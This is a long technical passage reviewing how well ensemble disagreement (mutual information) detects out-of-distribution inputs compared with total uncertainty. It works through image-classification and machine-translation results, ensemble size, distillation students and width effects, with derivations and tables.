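An unfamiliar photograph often makes every network in an ensemble unsure, while an unfamiliar sentence can make every translation model more confident than usual. Xia and Bouganis use this difference to explain their ImageNet results. Entropy detects an input when each network is unsure, but the networks can't disagree much in that case. If each network is confident and wrong, entropy doesn't detect the input, though disagreement still can if the networks are confident of different answers. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this happens with ImageNet-O and with translation models that copy foreign text.

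### Two limits on MI

The room for disagreement depends on the average member entropy, written here as $\bar h$, and on the number of members, $M$:

$$\text{MI} \le \ln K - \bar h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{MI} \le \ln M.$$

With 200 classes, $\ln K$ is 5.30 nats, so if the members' average entropy is 4.5 nats, MI can be at most 0.80 nats. An ensemble of five members cannot have an MI above 1.61 nats, whatever their entropy.

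RMI has no $\ln M$ limit. MI depends on the ratio $p_m(k)/\bar p(k)$, which never exceeds $M$ because the ensemble's average includes $1/M$ of each member's prediction. RMI depends on the inverse ratio, which grows without bound as $p_m(k)$ approaches zero. If two members favour different classes in a two-class problem, each with a probability of 0.999999, RMI is 6.21 nats, while MI stays below 0.693. High average entropy doesn't strictly limit RMI either, because a member can spread its probability evenly over 199 of 200 classes and give the last one almost nothing.

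### Does the entropy limit explain the ImageNet results?

For five networks and 200 classes, the two limits on MI are equal when $\bar h = \ln(200/5) = 3.69$ nats, the entropy of an even choice among 40 classes. The entropy limit is tighter only when $\bar h$ is above this value.

Suppose each of five networks spreads its probability evenly over 20 classes, which gives an average entropy of 3.00 nats. MI is zero if the 20 classes are the same for every network. If none of the classes overlap, the ensemble covers 100 classes, total uncertainty is 4.61 nats and MI is 1.61, the most that five networks can produce at any average entropy. Even if each network covers 80 classes, MI can reach 0.92, which happens when exactly two networks cover each class.

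The entropy limit prevents detection only if it falls below the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 nats, this requires an average entropy above 4.5 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 90 classes. A network might spread its probability over ten or twenty species when shown an unfamiliar bird, but 90 would be a lot. Xia and Bouganis write only that it is "difficult" for an ensemble to be diverse when its members are unsure. Their explanation is best read as describing a tendency of real networks, and it needs evidence beyond the inequality.

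Their plots do show the tendency. For each of three OOD sets, the plots show the joint distribution of average member entropy and MI, with contours for total uncertainty. The OOD images with high average entropy have low MI, so ranking by MI puts many of them below familiar images on which the networks confidently disagree. But familiar and OOD images with the same average entropy also have similar MI. The entropy limit, which is the same for both groups, can explain this only if MI is close to the limit. Otherwise, MI could still differ between the groups.

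One sentence in the paper states that average member entropy is "much lower on OOD data", but this must be a slip for "higher". Average member entropy detects OOD images with a mean AUROC of 88%, which is possible only if it is usually higher on them, and the sentences that follow depend on it being high.

If the explanation is right, MI should fall further behind as average member entropy gets better at detecting a set. Four of the sets, all of ordinary photographs, fit this prediction. The values are AUROC in per cent.

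| OOD set | Average member entropy | MI | MI's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes similar to the trained ones | 79.75 | 77.94 | 1.81 |
| Caltech-45 (everyday objects) | 88.22 | 83.75 | 4.47 |
| OpenImage-O (everyday objects) | 88.29 | 83.46 | 4.83 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 91.67 | 81.97 | 9.70 |

A better baseline would widen the deficit somewhat even if MI did equally well. But MI does worse on iNaturalist than on either set of everyday objects, while entropy does better there, as we'd expect if the species photographs made all the networks unsure at once. The evidence still comes from only one ensemble, and the average deficit on the other five sets is 4.1 points.

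### Why image classifiers become less sure

A network has no training examples that tell it to be unsure about a colonoscopy frame, so its uncertainty needs an explanation. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trace it to two by-products of ordinary training. Let $z$ be the vector of activations that the last layer receives, and let $w_k$ be that layer's weight vector for class $k$. Leaving out a small constant, the logit for the class is

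$$v_k = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. A network is confident when $z$ is long and points towards one class.

The first by-product is the arrangement of the weight vectors. Training favours vectors of equal length that point as far apart as possible. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks come reasonably close to this, though the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, are somewhat closer together. The second by-product is that a deep network filters its input for the features that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks many of these features, which makes $z$ shorter, or combines them in ways that no trained class does, which makes $z$ point between classes.

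Three classes are enough to show both effects. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and are 120° apart.

| Activations | Logits | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Length 6, towards the first class | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998 |
| Length 1, towards the first class | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.69 |
| Length 6, midway between the first two | 3, 3, −6 | 0.50 |

Pearce and colleagues tested how much the arrangement matters by fixing the last layer's weights in several patterns and training the rest of a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but AUROC on pictures of clothing was high only when the last layer's weights were evenly spread or learned during training. Accuracy on familiar images therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will be unsure about unfamiliar ones.

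This account has limits, since a network with only two input dimensions can become more confident the further a point lies from the data. Pearce and colleagues also leave out adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network. They find that when entropy fails on common image benchmarks, it is mainly because some unfamiliar images produce activations that overlap with those of a trained class. The dogs that Li and colleagues' network labelled as trucks are an example.

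### Unsure in the same way

Unsure networks agree only if they are unsure about the same classes, as the example with 20 classes each showed. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give a reason to expect that they will be, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They find that a network's predictions tend towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is each class's share of the training labels.

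Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured the size of each shift by how well a small separate model, trained for the purpose, could distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Predictions generally moved closer to the constant as the shift grew. The signal from unfamiliar inputs weakened in the networks' later layers, until terms that don't depend on the input largely determined the output. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and Kang and colleagues don't claim to know exactly when it holds.

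Networks in a deep ensemble train on the same labels, so their predictions should all tend towards the same constant. This would reduce MI even where the entropy limit allows it to be high. Suppose there are two classes and 90% of the training labels belong to the first. If two networks both predict (0.9, 0.1), their average entropy is 0.325 nats, which would allow an MI of up to 0.368 nats, but their MI is zero because they agree. Kang and colleagues did not measure disagreement between networks, so this convergence between networks is an inference from their result.

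If it is correct, disagreement may first rise and then fall as inputs become stranger. In this hypothetical example, uncertainty is in nats.

| Input | Members' predictions | Total uncertainty | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Very unfamiliar | (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) | 0.693 | 0.005 |

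An MI detector with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the second input and accept the third. Mucsányi and colleagues' dropout results are consistent with this, because measures of disagreement fell behind the alternatives as images became more corrupted.

### Images chosen because a network was confident

ImageNet-O is an exception because its creators selected unfamiliar images on which a trained ResNet made confident predictions, which excluded many of the images that entropy would catch. Xia and Bouganis tested nine datasets and found that a single network's entropy had its lowest AUROC, 76.5%, on ImageNet-O, where MI was the best of the ensemble's uncertainty scores. They suggest that the ensemble members are individually more confident on these images and therefore more diverse.

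The way the images were selected could favour disagreement. Nearly every network probably misclassifies some of them, but the original ResNet may have misclassified others because of accidents in its training. Another network might be equally confident about a different class for those images. Selecting images by one network's confidence would then collect some on which new networks confidently make different mistakes.

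This exception supports the explanation but is a poor reason to prefer MI in general, because the unfamiliar images a deployed classifier receives aren't normally selected for its confidence in them. Even on ImageNet-O, Ryabinin and colleagues' measure of disagreement detected unfamiliar images only modestly well.

### When translation models copy

Translation models often copy sentences in an unfamiliar language with high confidence. Text input alone can't explain this, since Kang and colleagues included a text classifier among the networks whose predictions tend towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. Translation models may behave differently because, unlike classifiers, they can answer by repeating their input.

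Suppose two ensemble members copy a French word with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9 and give the rest to one alternative. Total uncertainty is 0.213 nats, MI is 0.022 and RMI is 0.032. If the members agree that a familiar sentence has five equally good next words, total uncertainty is 1.61 nats, and MI and RMI are zero. Total uncertainty therefore ranks the French word as more familiar than the sentence, while MI and RMI correctly rank it as less familiar. Both values for the French word are far below 0.693, the limit on MI for two members, so the limit doesn't explain why RMI is larger. If both members copied the word with a probability of 0.99, MI and RMI would be zero. Something close to this may have happened when the English–French models received German.

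Malinin and Gales also ran an experiment that controls for copying. They used teacher forcing, which supplies a fixed output instead of letting the model generate one, and measured the uncertainty at each token of that output. The familiar inputs were English sentences with their correct translations. For the OOD inputs, they changed the language of the source, the output or both. Supplying an English version of a French or German sentence as the output prevents copying, while supplying the source sentence itself forces it. The table gives AUROC in per cent, using token-averaged scores.

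| Models | Source and supplied output | Total uncertainty | MI | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | German, English | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| English–German | French, English | 100.0 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| English–French | French, English | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| English–French | German, English | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| English–German | German, copied | 22.4 | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| English–German | English, copied | 62.2 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
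| English–French | French, copied | 28.8 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| English–French | English, copied | 39.4 | 84.3 | 87.4 |

Without copying, MI ranges from 2.4 points behind total uncertainty to about one point ahead. When the English–German models generated their own output, MI led by about 35 points on both French and German. Nearly all of MI's advantage on foreign text therefore seems to depend on copying.

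The control is imperfect because these models were never trained to generate English. Their high entropy may come from the strange output as much as from the foreign source, which would make detection artificially easy. Disagreement also could not show an advantage when scores were already near 100%. But in Vazhentsev and colleagues' English–Russian models, which generated their own output, total uncertainty also did not fall sharply on French text, and it beat MI.

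### How sentence length affects confidence

Total uncertainty can also fall because an output is long. Fathullah and colleagues plotted it against output length for their English–German ensemble and found a negative correlation on both news and medical text. The models become more confident as a translation proceeds. Malinin and Gales note that uncertainty depends more on the source early in an output and more on the preceding output later.

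Dividing by length doesn't remove this effect. Suppose the first ten tokens of every translation have an entropy of 2 nats each and all later tokens have 1 nat. The average is 1.5 nats for a 20-token translation and 1.25 for a 40-token one, so a detector would treat the longer sentence as more familiar.

The English–German results fit the length explanation, but length can't explain all of MI's advantage. In English–German, the familiar news sentences average 27.6 tokens, compared with 21.1 for the Reddit posts, 30.9 for the medical text and 35.4 for the Kyoto articles. Total uncertainty's AUROC falls as the unfamiliar sentences get longer, from 64.5% on Reddit to 48.0% on the medical text and 30.1% on Kyoto. In English–Russian, the medical and news sentences are about the same length, at 30.3 and 30.9 tokens, yet total uncertainty's AUROC on the medical text is only 39.3%, and MI's is about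 14 points higher.

Fathullah and colleagues don't match their familiar and OOD sentences by length. The closest thing to a control for length in their study is a single network that they trained to imitate an ensemble, because its total uncertainty has almost no correlation with length. This network represents the spread of the ensemble members' logits with a Laplace distribution. The table shows MI's gain in AUROC over total uncertainty, in points, for the ensemble and for the imitating network.

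| Models and OOD text | Ensemble | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, medical | +13.9 | +8.0 |
| English–German, Kyoto | +13.9 | +11.0 |
| English–German, Reddit | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| English–Russian, medical | +13.9 | +12.4 |
| English–Russian, Kyoto | +9.3 | +7.0 |
| English–Russian, Reddit | −1.8 | −2.4 |

On the medical and Kyoto texts, MI keeps more than half of its advantage in every case, which suggests that length accounts for only part of it. But the comparison changes more than length, and the distribution may improve detection in other ways. When Fathullah and colleagues fitted the same kind of distribution directly to five real networks, detection of medical text using total uncertainty rose from 48.0% to 62.5%. They also plotted the relationship with length only for the English–German models.

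Some of the remaining confidence on medical text may be justified, because Malinin and Gales's English–German models seem to translate medical English at least as well as news.

### Shuffled English and Reddit posts

Shuffled English is a problem for any strong version of the explanation. With the English–German models, MI detects it better than total uncertainty does, by 14 points. Under the explanation, disagreement should add little here, because the models become less sure on shuffled English and total uncertainty already detects it well. Length is unlikely to cause the gap, because the shuffled sentences contain the same tokens as the familiar ones.

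In this case, the entropy limit leaves the models plenty of room to disagree, even when they are much less sure than usual. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens and ten models, it becomes the tighter limit only when average member entropy exceeds 8.3 nats, which is the entropy of an even choice among 4,000 tokens. Total uncertainty is also hard to interpret, because many familiar sentences are ambiguous and have high entropy too. Shuffled English therefore fits the explanation based on ambiguity better than the one based on the entropy limit.

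Total uncertainty was usually higher on the Reddit posts than on news, the reverse of the medical text. This left less for disagreement to correct, which can explain why MI led by 14 points on the medical text but had no advantage on the Reddit posts. Ambiguity in the familiar inputs can't explain that difference alone, because Fathullah and colleagues compared both datasets with the same news sentences.

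But the Reddit posts are also shorter than the news sentences, and the ensemble is less confident on short outputs, so some of total uncertainty's success there may come from length rather than informal language. The imitating network largely lacks this length effect, yet its MI still has no consistent advantage on these posts.

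## Whether a small ensemble's disagreement reflects missing knowledge

Disagreement may also detect shifted photographs poorly because a small ensemble estimates it badly. Many networks can fit the same training data, and a deep ensemble contains only five or ten of them, trained the same way from different random seeds. If a wider sample of networks would disagree on unfamiliar images, knowledge uncertainty could be a good sign of shift even where MI from a small ensemble is not.

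If an ensemble is too small, chance partly determines how much its members differ on an image. The members can also be too similar, if training always produces networks that extrapolate alike. Adding members trained in the same way would average out the chance variation but would not make the ensemble more diverse.

### How much of the error is chance

When the members' predictions differ only slightly, MI is close to half the sum of their variances, each divided by the average probability of the class:

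$$\text{MI} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\text{Var}_m[p_m(k)]}{\bar p(k)}$$

On average, the variance among $M$ members is $(M-1)/M$ of the variance in an unlimited ensemble, which is 80% for five members and 95% for twenty. This shortfall lowers every score by the same proportion, so it doesn't harm detection. However, random variation around the average can harm detection by giving a familiar image a higher score than an unfamiliar one.

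Suppose there are two classes and the members' probabilities are normally distributed around 0.5, with four times as much variance on every OOD input as on every familiar one. An infinitely large ensemble would separate the two groups perfectly. Ranking inputs by the variance among two members gives an AUROC of only 70%. Five members give 90%, ten give 97% and twenty give more than 99%. With many classes, chance errors partly cancel when summed across them, so a small ensemble should lose less AUROC. But if chance errors were the main reason MI does poorly on images, it should do clearly better with four times as many members.

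### Ensembles of five, ten and twenty networks

Fathullah and Gales (*Self-Distribution Distillation*, 2022) ran this test on CIFAR-100. They started with five small DenseNets, each with 0.8 million parameters, and tried to detect scenes from LSUN, objects from TinyImageNet, and house numbers. They either shrank or randomly cropped the larger pictures to fit the networks' input. The table gives AUROC in per cent. Confidence is the ensemble's probability for its most likely class, with low values flagged as OOD.

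| OOD images | One network's entropy | Confidence | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, resized | 79.8 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 79.2 |
| Scenes, cropped | 85.7 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 79.5 | 81.7 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 79.2 | 80.9 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| House numbers | 81.8 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.0 |

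MI does worse than confidence on the scenes, by 5.5 points when they are cropped, and about as well or slightly better on the other images. Total uncertainty does better than MI on all five sets. Cropping and resizing the same scenes changes MI's deficit from 4 points to 9, so the way researchers prepare the OOD images affects the comparison.

These results disappointed Fathullah and Gales, because MI had done better in earlier work. They therefore trained ensembles of ten and twenty networks to see whether five had been too few.

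| OOD images | Score | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, resized | Total uncertainty | 82.9 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Scenes, resized | MI | 79.2 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Scenes, cropped | Total uncertainty | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Scenes, cropped | MI | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| House numbers | Total uncertainty | 87.2 | 87.0 | 86.6 |
| House numbers | MI | 85.0 | 83.9 | 84.1 |

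With twenty ensemble members, MI gains less than two points on the scenes and loses about one on the house numbers. Total uncertainty also improves on the scenes, so its lead over MI narrows by less than a point there. On the house numbers, its lead widens slightly. Fathullah and Gales conclude that the limited number of members does not explain why MI is the weaker score, and these results support that conclusion.

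In earlier work, Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 VGG-16s on CIFAR-100, and it detected scenes 6 points better with mutual information (MI) than with total uncertainty. Differences in network design and training are a likelier cause of the differing results than the use of 100 members instead of twenty, because the gains were already small between ten and twenty members.

### A different estimate of knowledge uncertainty

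Self-distribution distillation gets a spread of predictions from a single network. For each training image, the network multiplies the input to its last layer by several samples of random noise, producing a prediction from each. It also learns to describe the spread of these predictions with a Dirichlet distribution. After training, one pass without noise gives an average prediction, an average entropy and the mutual information (MI).

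Fathullah and Gales then trained five such networks and taught a single student network to imitate all five. One kind of student predicts a Dirichlet distribution, and another uses a Gaussian to describe how the five networks' Dirichlet distributions differ. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

| OOD images | Ordinary ensemble, MI | One self-distilled network, MI | Dirichlet student, total | Dirichlet student, MI | Gaussian student, MI |
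|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, resized | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 80.7 |
| Scenes, cropped | 80.4 | 84.1 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 76.0 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 81.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 82.3 | 86.4 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 88.5 |
| House numbers | 85.0 | 81.2 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 74.5 |

The Dirichlet student's MI detects distribution shift better than the student's total uncertainty on four of the five sets, and better than the ordinary ensemble's MI on all five. A score called knowledge uncertainty can therefore be the better detector on photographs if it isn't computed from the disagreement among five networks.

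This score probably does not measure missing knowledge more faithfully. Fathullah and Gales acknowledge that the Dirichlet student loses the differences between the five networks it imitates. The Gaussian student keeps those differences, yet its MI does much worse on cropped scenes and house numbers.

The mathematics of the Dirichlet suggests another reason for the good results. The distribution has one positive number $\alpha_k$ per class, and their sum $\alpha_0$ controls how tightly it concentrates around its average. When all the $\alpha_k$ are large,

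$$\text{MI} \approx \frac{K-1}{2(\alpha_0+1)}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k e^{v_k},$$

where $v_k$ are the network's logits. The sum on the right is the one inside the energy score, so MI rises as the energy rises. The match is only rough with 100 classes, because many of the $\alpha_k$ may be small. Still, the student may be a good detector for the same reason as the energy score, without capturing any more of what the networks have not learned.

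### Why larger networks may agree more

Fathullah and Gales repeated the experiment with a much larger network, a WideResNet. MI scored between 61% and 73% on the five sets, which was 9 to 15 points below total uncertainty. It also scored below a single network's entropy on every set. The WideResNets were about as accurate as the DenseNets, so a general loss of quality doesn't explain the drop.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, a paper he later revised, argues that disagreement shrinks as networks grow because a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. The argument starts with real ensembles. Suppose four networks predict (0.99, 0.01), (0.01, 0.99), (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Their MI is 0.637 nats. If we put one network of each kind into each of two groups and average within the groups, both groups predict (0.5, 0.5), so the MI between the groups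 is zero. The disagreement still exists, but only inside the groups:

$$\text{MI}_{\text{all networks}} = \text{MI}_{\text{between groups}} + \text{average MI}_{\text{within groups}}$$

As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce. The groups' averages therefore converge, even on inputs where the networks within each group disagree strongly.

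Kirsch suggests that the units of a wide layer can act like an ensemble. Later layers add up the units' outputs, which may hide differences that would have been visible in a narrower network. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles, and its MI would not include the disagreement inside each member.

He also connects the idea to the theory of infinitely wide networks, writing that training them leads to the same function whatever their initial weights. He calls the connection speculative, and it holds only under particular conditions. With standard random weights, even an infinitely wide network starts as a random function. Training removes that randomness at the training points but not necessarily elsewhere, so such networks can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

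#### The experiments on size

The clearest demonstration uses real groups of networks. Kirsch trained 24 small Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and divided them into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to 2 groups of twelve. As the groups grew, MI between them on images of house numbers fell steadily, and its AUROC slowly fell too. But having fewer groups also makes the MI estimate much noisier and its $\ln M$ limit much tighter, so the worse detection could have causes other than greater agreement between the groups.

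The test on individual networks changes only their width. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits. The narrowest networks had 64 and 32 units in their two hidden layers, and the widest had 128 times as many in each. The OOD inputs were pictures of clothing.

| Width | Mean MI on digits (nats) | Mean MI on clothing (nats) | AUROC of MI | AUROC of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
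| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

MI on the clothing fell by half, while accuracy on the digits stayed at about 98%. MI still became a slightly better detector, because it fell even further on the digits. Mean MI was about 6 times as high on clothing as on digits in the narrowest networks, and more than 11 times as high in the widest. A collapse in disagreement therefore makes MI misleading as a measure of how much knowledge is missing, but it harms detection only if it changes how the inputs rank by MI.

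Detection may suffer more on harder images. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found a marked deterioration when they trained similar networks on CIFAR-10 instead of digits. The WideResNet results are also consistent with this, though WideResNets and DenseNets differ in more than size.

#### Recovering the hidden disagreement

If a large network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract one. Kirsch took one of the wide digit networks and learned ten masks, each keeping some of its weights and removing the rest. The masks were trained to differ from one another while each left a network that still classified the training digits well. The resulting networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained ones.

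This fits the hypothesis, but the training would favour varied subnetworks whether or not the original network used them as an ensemble. The extracted ensemble was also a worse detector than the original network when Kirsch compared their entropies.

He tried a simpler extraction on large pre-trained image classifiers, which average their features over different parts of a picture just before the last layer. Removing this average gives a separate prediction for each part. Disagreement between these predictions only sometimes helped in deciding which ImageNet predictions to withhold, and he did not use it to detect shift. The predictions may also disagree simply because the parts show different things.

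Kirsch says that his findings are consistent with hidden ensembles but do not prove that hidden ensembles cause the collapse. The collapse also does not fit the conflict between the image and translation results. If size alone ruined disagreement, disagreement should do worst in translation, where the models are much larger. The English–German models in the study by Fathullah and colleagues have 61 million parameters each, about 75 times as many as the DenseNets, and their English–Russian models have 271 million. Yet MI beat total uncertainty by the same 13.9 points on medical text with both sizes of model. The larger models also had about 13 times as much training text, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

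### What differences in random seed capture

Defenders of deep ensembles can reply that random seeds already produce most of the disagreement that a fuller estimate would find. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Jain and Bates, gives evidence for this by comparing an ensemble with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new training data by randomly reweighting the existing examples and retraining. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap's MI approaches the exact Bayesian value as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that the data can determine its parameters, which they admit is hard to defend for neural networks.

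In the bootstrap, each network has both its own reweighted dataset and its own random seed. Let $p_{b,s}$ be the prediction of the network trained on dataset $b$ with seed $s$, let $\bar p_b$ be the average over seeds for one dataset, and let $\bar p$ be the average over everything. With $B$ datasets and $B$ seeds for each,

$$\text{MI}_{\text{bootstrap}} = \underbrace{H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{B}\sum_b H[\bar p_b]}_{\text{data sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b\Big(H[\bar p_b] - \frac{1}{B}\sum_s H[p_{b,s}]\Big)}_{\text{training randomness}}$$

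This is the same identity that Kirsch uses, with one group for each dataset. If every network trained on one dataset predicts (0.99, 0.01), and every network trained on another predicts (0.01, 0.99), all 0.637 nats of MI come from data sampling. A deep ensemble would then have an MI of zero, because its members are all trained on the same data. If two seeds instead produce these two predictions whichever dataset is used, all the MI comes from training randomness, and an ensemble can detect it.

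Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble of ten. For ImageNet, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels, they could manage only four of each. The other two tasks were classifying skin lesions, with just 900 training images, and classifying news articles, with a small pre-trained language model. The middle columns give slopes, which show how large one quantity is relative to another across the test inputs.

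| Task | Data sampling relative to training randomness | Ensemble MI relative to training randomness | Rank correlation of ensemble MI with training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training randomness accounts for more of the disagreement than data sampling does in every task, and the ordinary ensemble closely reproduces the part due to training randomness. The slopes imply that the ensemble's MI is about 78% of the bootstrap's total on CIFAR-10 and 54% to 62% on the other tasks. The real shares may be higher, because an average over only four seeds still contains a quarter of the variance between seeds, which the method attributes to data sampling. When disagreement is small, this error adds about $1/B$ to the first slope, which is half of ImageNet's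 0.50 and nearly half of CIFAR-10's 0.21.

The high rank correlations support the defenders more than the shares do, because detection depends on how inputs are ranked. But the correlations are between the ensemble's disagreement and the part due to training randomness, not the bootstrap's total. Jain and Bates also used ordinary test data, and data sampling could matter much more on unfamiliar inputs, where a few unusual training examples may determine what a network predicts.

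They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting data would, because averaging over seeds removes the larger part of it. If so, much of an ensemble's MI reflects how unstable the training is. Instability and missing knowledge are related, since Mucsányi and colleagues found that MI also falls with more training data, but a good estimate of instability is not necessarily a good estimate of missing knowledge.

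### Better detection from the same five networks

Fathullah and colleagues show that a fixed set of networks can contain more information about shift than MI captures. For each possible next token, they fitted a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, to the normalised logits from the five English–German models. They then drew new logits from these distributions, converted them into probabilities, and calculated total uncertainty and MI as if the draws were members of a larger ensemble.

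The student network, trained to imitate an ensemble, predicts such a distribution directly. Its teachers were ensembles of checkpoints from one training run, not the five independent models. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| OOD text | Ensemble, total | Ensemble, MI | Laplace-fitted, total | Laplace-fitted, MI | Student, total | Student, MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 48.0 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 72.1 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
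| Kyoto | 30.1 | 44.0 | 34.8 | 55.4 | 37.8 | 48.8 |
| Reddit | 64.5 | 63.7 | 63.8 | 56.1 | 65.1 | 66.8 |

The fit raises MI's AUROC by about 10 points on the medical text and 11 on the Kyoto articles, without training another network, but lowers it by almost 8 points on the Reddit posts. The student has a higher AUROC than the plain ensemble's MI on all three datasets. It uses a quarter of the ensemble's parameters and translates about as well.

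The Laplace distribution is fitted to each token's logit separately, so it can combine one member's logit for one word with another member's logit for a different word. The result can be a prediction that no network in the ensemble would make, so the improvement is not necessarily the effect of a larger sample of networks. For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the MI is 0.368 nats. Mixing their logits independently gives (0.5, 0.5) half of the time, although both members made confident predictions, and lowers the MI to 0.184 nats.

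The long tails have another effect. If a logit follows a Laplace distribution with centre $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, the average of its exponential is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[e^{z}] = \frac{e^{\mu}}{1-\sigma^2} \qquad (\sigma < 1),$$

which is 1.3 times $e^{\mu}$ when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and more than 5 times when $\sigma$ is 0.9. Sampling can thus give real weight to a word that all the members consider unlikely, provided they disagree about how unlikely it is. Ordinary MI almost ignores such disagreement because the probabilities are so small. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it could add up to a useful signal on some texts and to noise on others, which might account for the loss on Reddit.

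Fathullah and colleagues leave the cause open, but they show that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. On medical text, a student that used a Gaussian reached 71.7% with MI, close to the Laplace student, while one that used a Dirichlet reached only 57.1%, below the ensembles that taught it. But on CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student had the better MI on the scenes and house numbers. No distribution is best everywhere, although we might expect one to be if it simply came closest to the truth.

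The saved-state ensembles detected shift slightly better than five independent networks. Their MI averaged 62.6% on the medical text and 47.4% on the Kyoto articles, compared with 61.9% and 44.0% for the independent networks. The members of a saved-state ensemble come from a single training run, with a high learning rate to move the network away from each saved state before the next. If detection depended on a broad sample of possible models, these ensembles should have done worse.

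### Can poor estimates explain the conflict?

Ensemble size can't be the whole explanation, because Ryabinin and colleagues' comparison used ten members on both tasks. But the same number of members might give a better estimate for a sentence than for a photograph, because the translation score averages disagreement over many tokens. In the two-class example with normally distributed predictions, the variance measured from five members has a standard deviation equal to 71% of its expected value. Averaging over 30 tokens would reduce this to 13% if the errors at different tokens were independent. The errors aren't independent, since one member may be unusual throughout a sentence, so the true reduction is smaller. Averaging still gives translation an advantage over image classification, and does the same for segmentation, where a score combines thousands of pixels.

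Several results limit how much this can explain. Speech recognition also averages over tokens, yet disagreement has no clear advantage there. Precipitation forecasts consist of a single label, with no tokens to average over, yet mutual information beats total uncertainty by 17 points with ten models. On CIFAR-100, increasing the ensemble from five to twenty networks removed much of the chance variation, but total uncertainty still did better.

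Estimation error could determine which measure scores higher when the two are close. On three ImageNet test sets, Ryabinin and colleagues' measure of disagreement trailed total uncertainty by only 2 to 4.5 points, and a somewhat better estimate might reverse that order. A gain of that size would not close the 9-point gap on Xia and Bouganis's species photographs. Disagreement would also keep its lead on French text with the English–German models even if it lost a few points.

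Similarity among the members is harder to rule out as an explanation than small ensemble size, because every extra DenseNet came from the same training procedure. If deep ensembles are as unrepresentative as Abe and colleagues conclude, twenty members are no more representative than five. Fathullah and Gales changed the training procedure for one image ensemble, building it from five self-distilled networks. Its detection score using MI rose from 82.3% to 89.7% on cropped TinyImageNet images, higher than with total uncertainty, but MI still did worse than total uncertainty on the other four sets. That MI also includes the spread within each network's Dirichlet distribution, so the gain may not come from greater differences between the networks.
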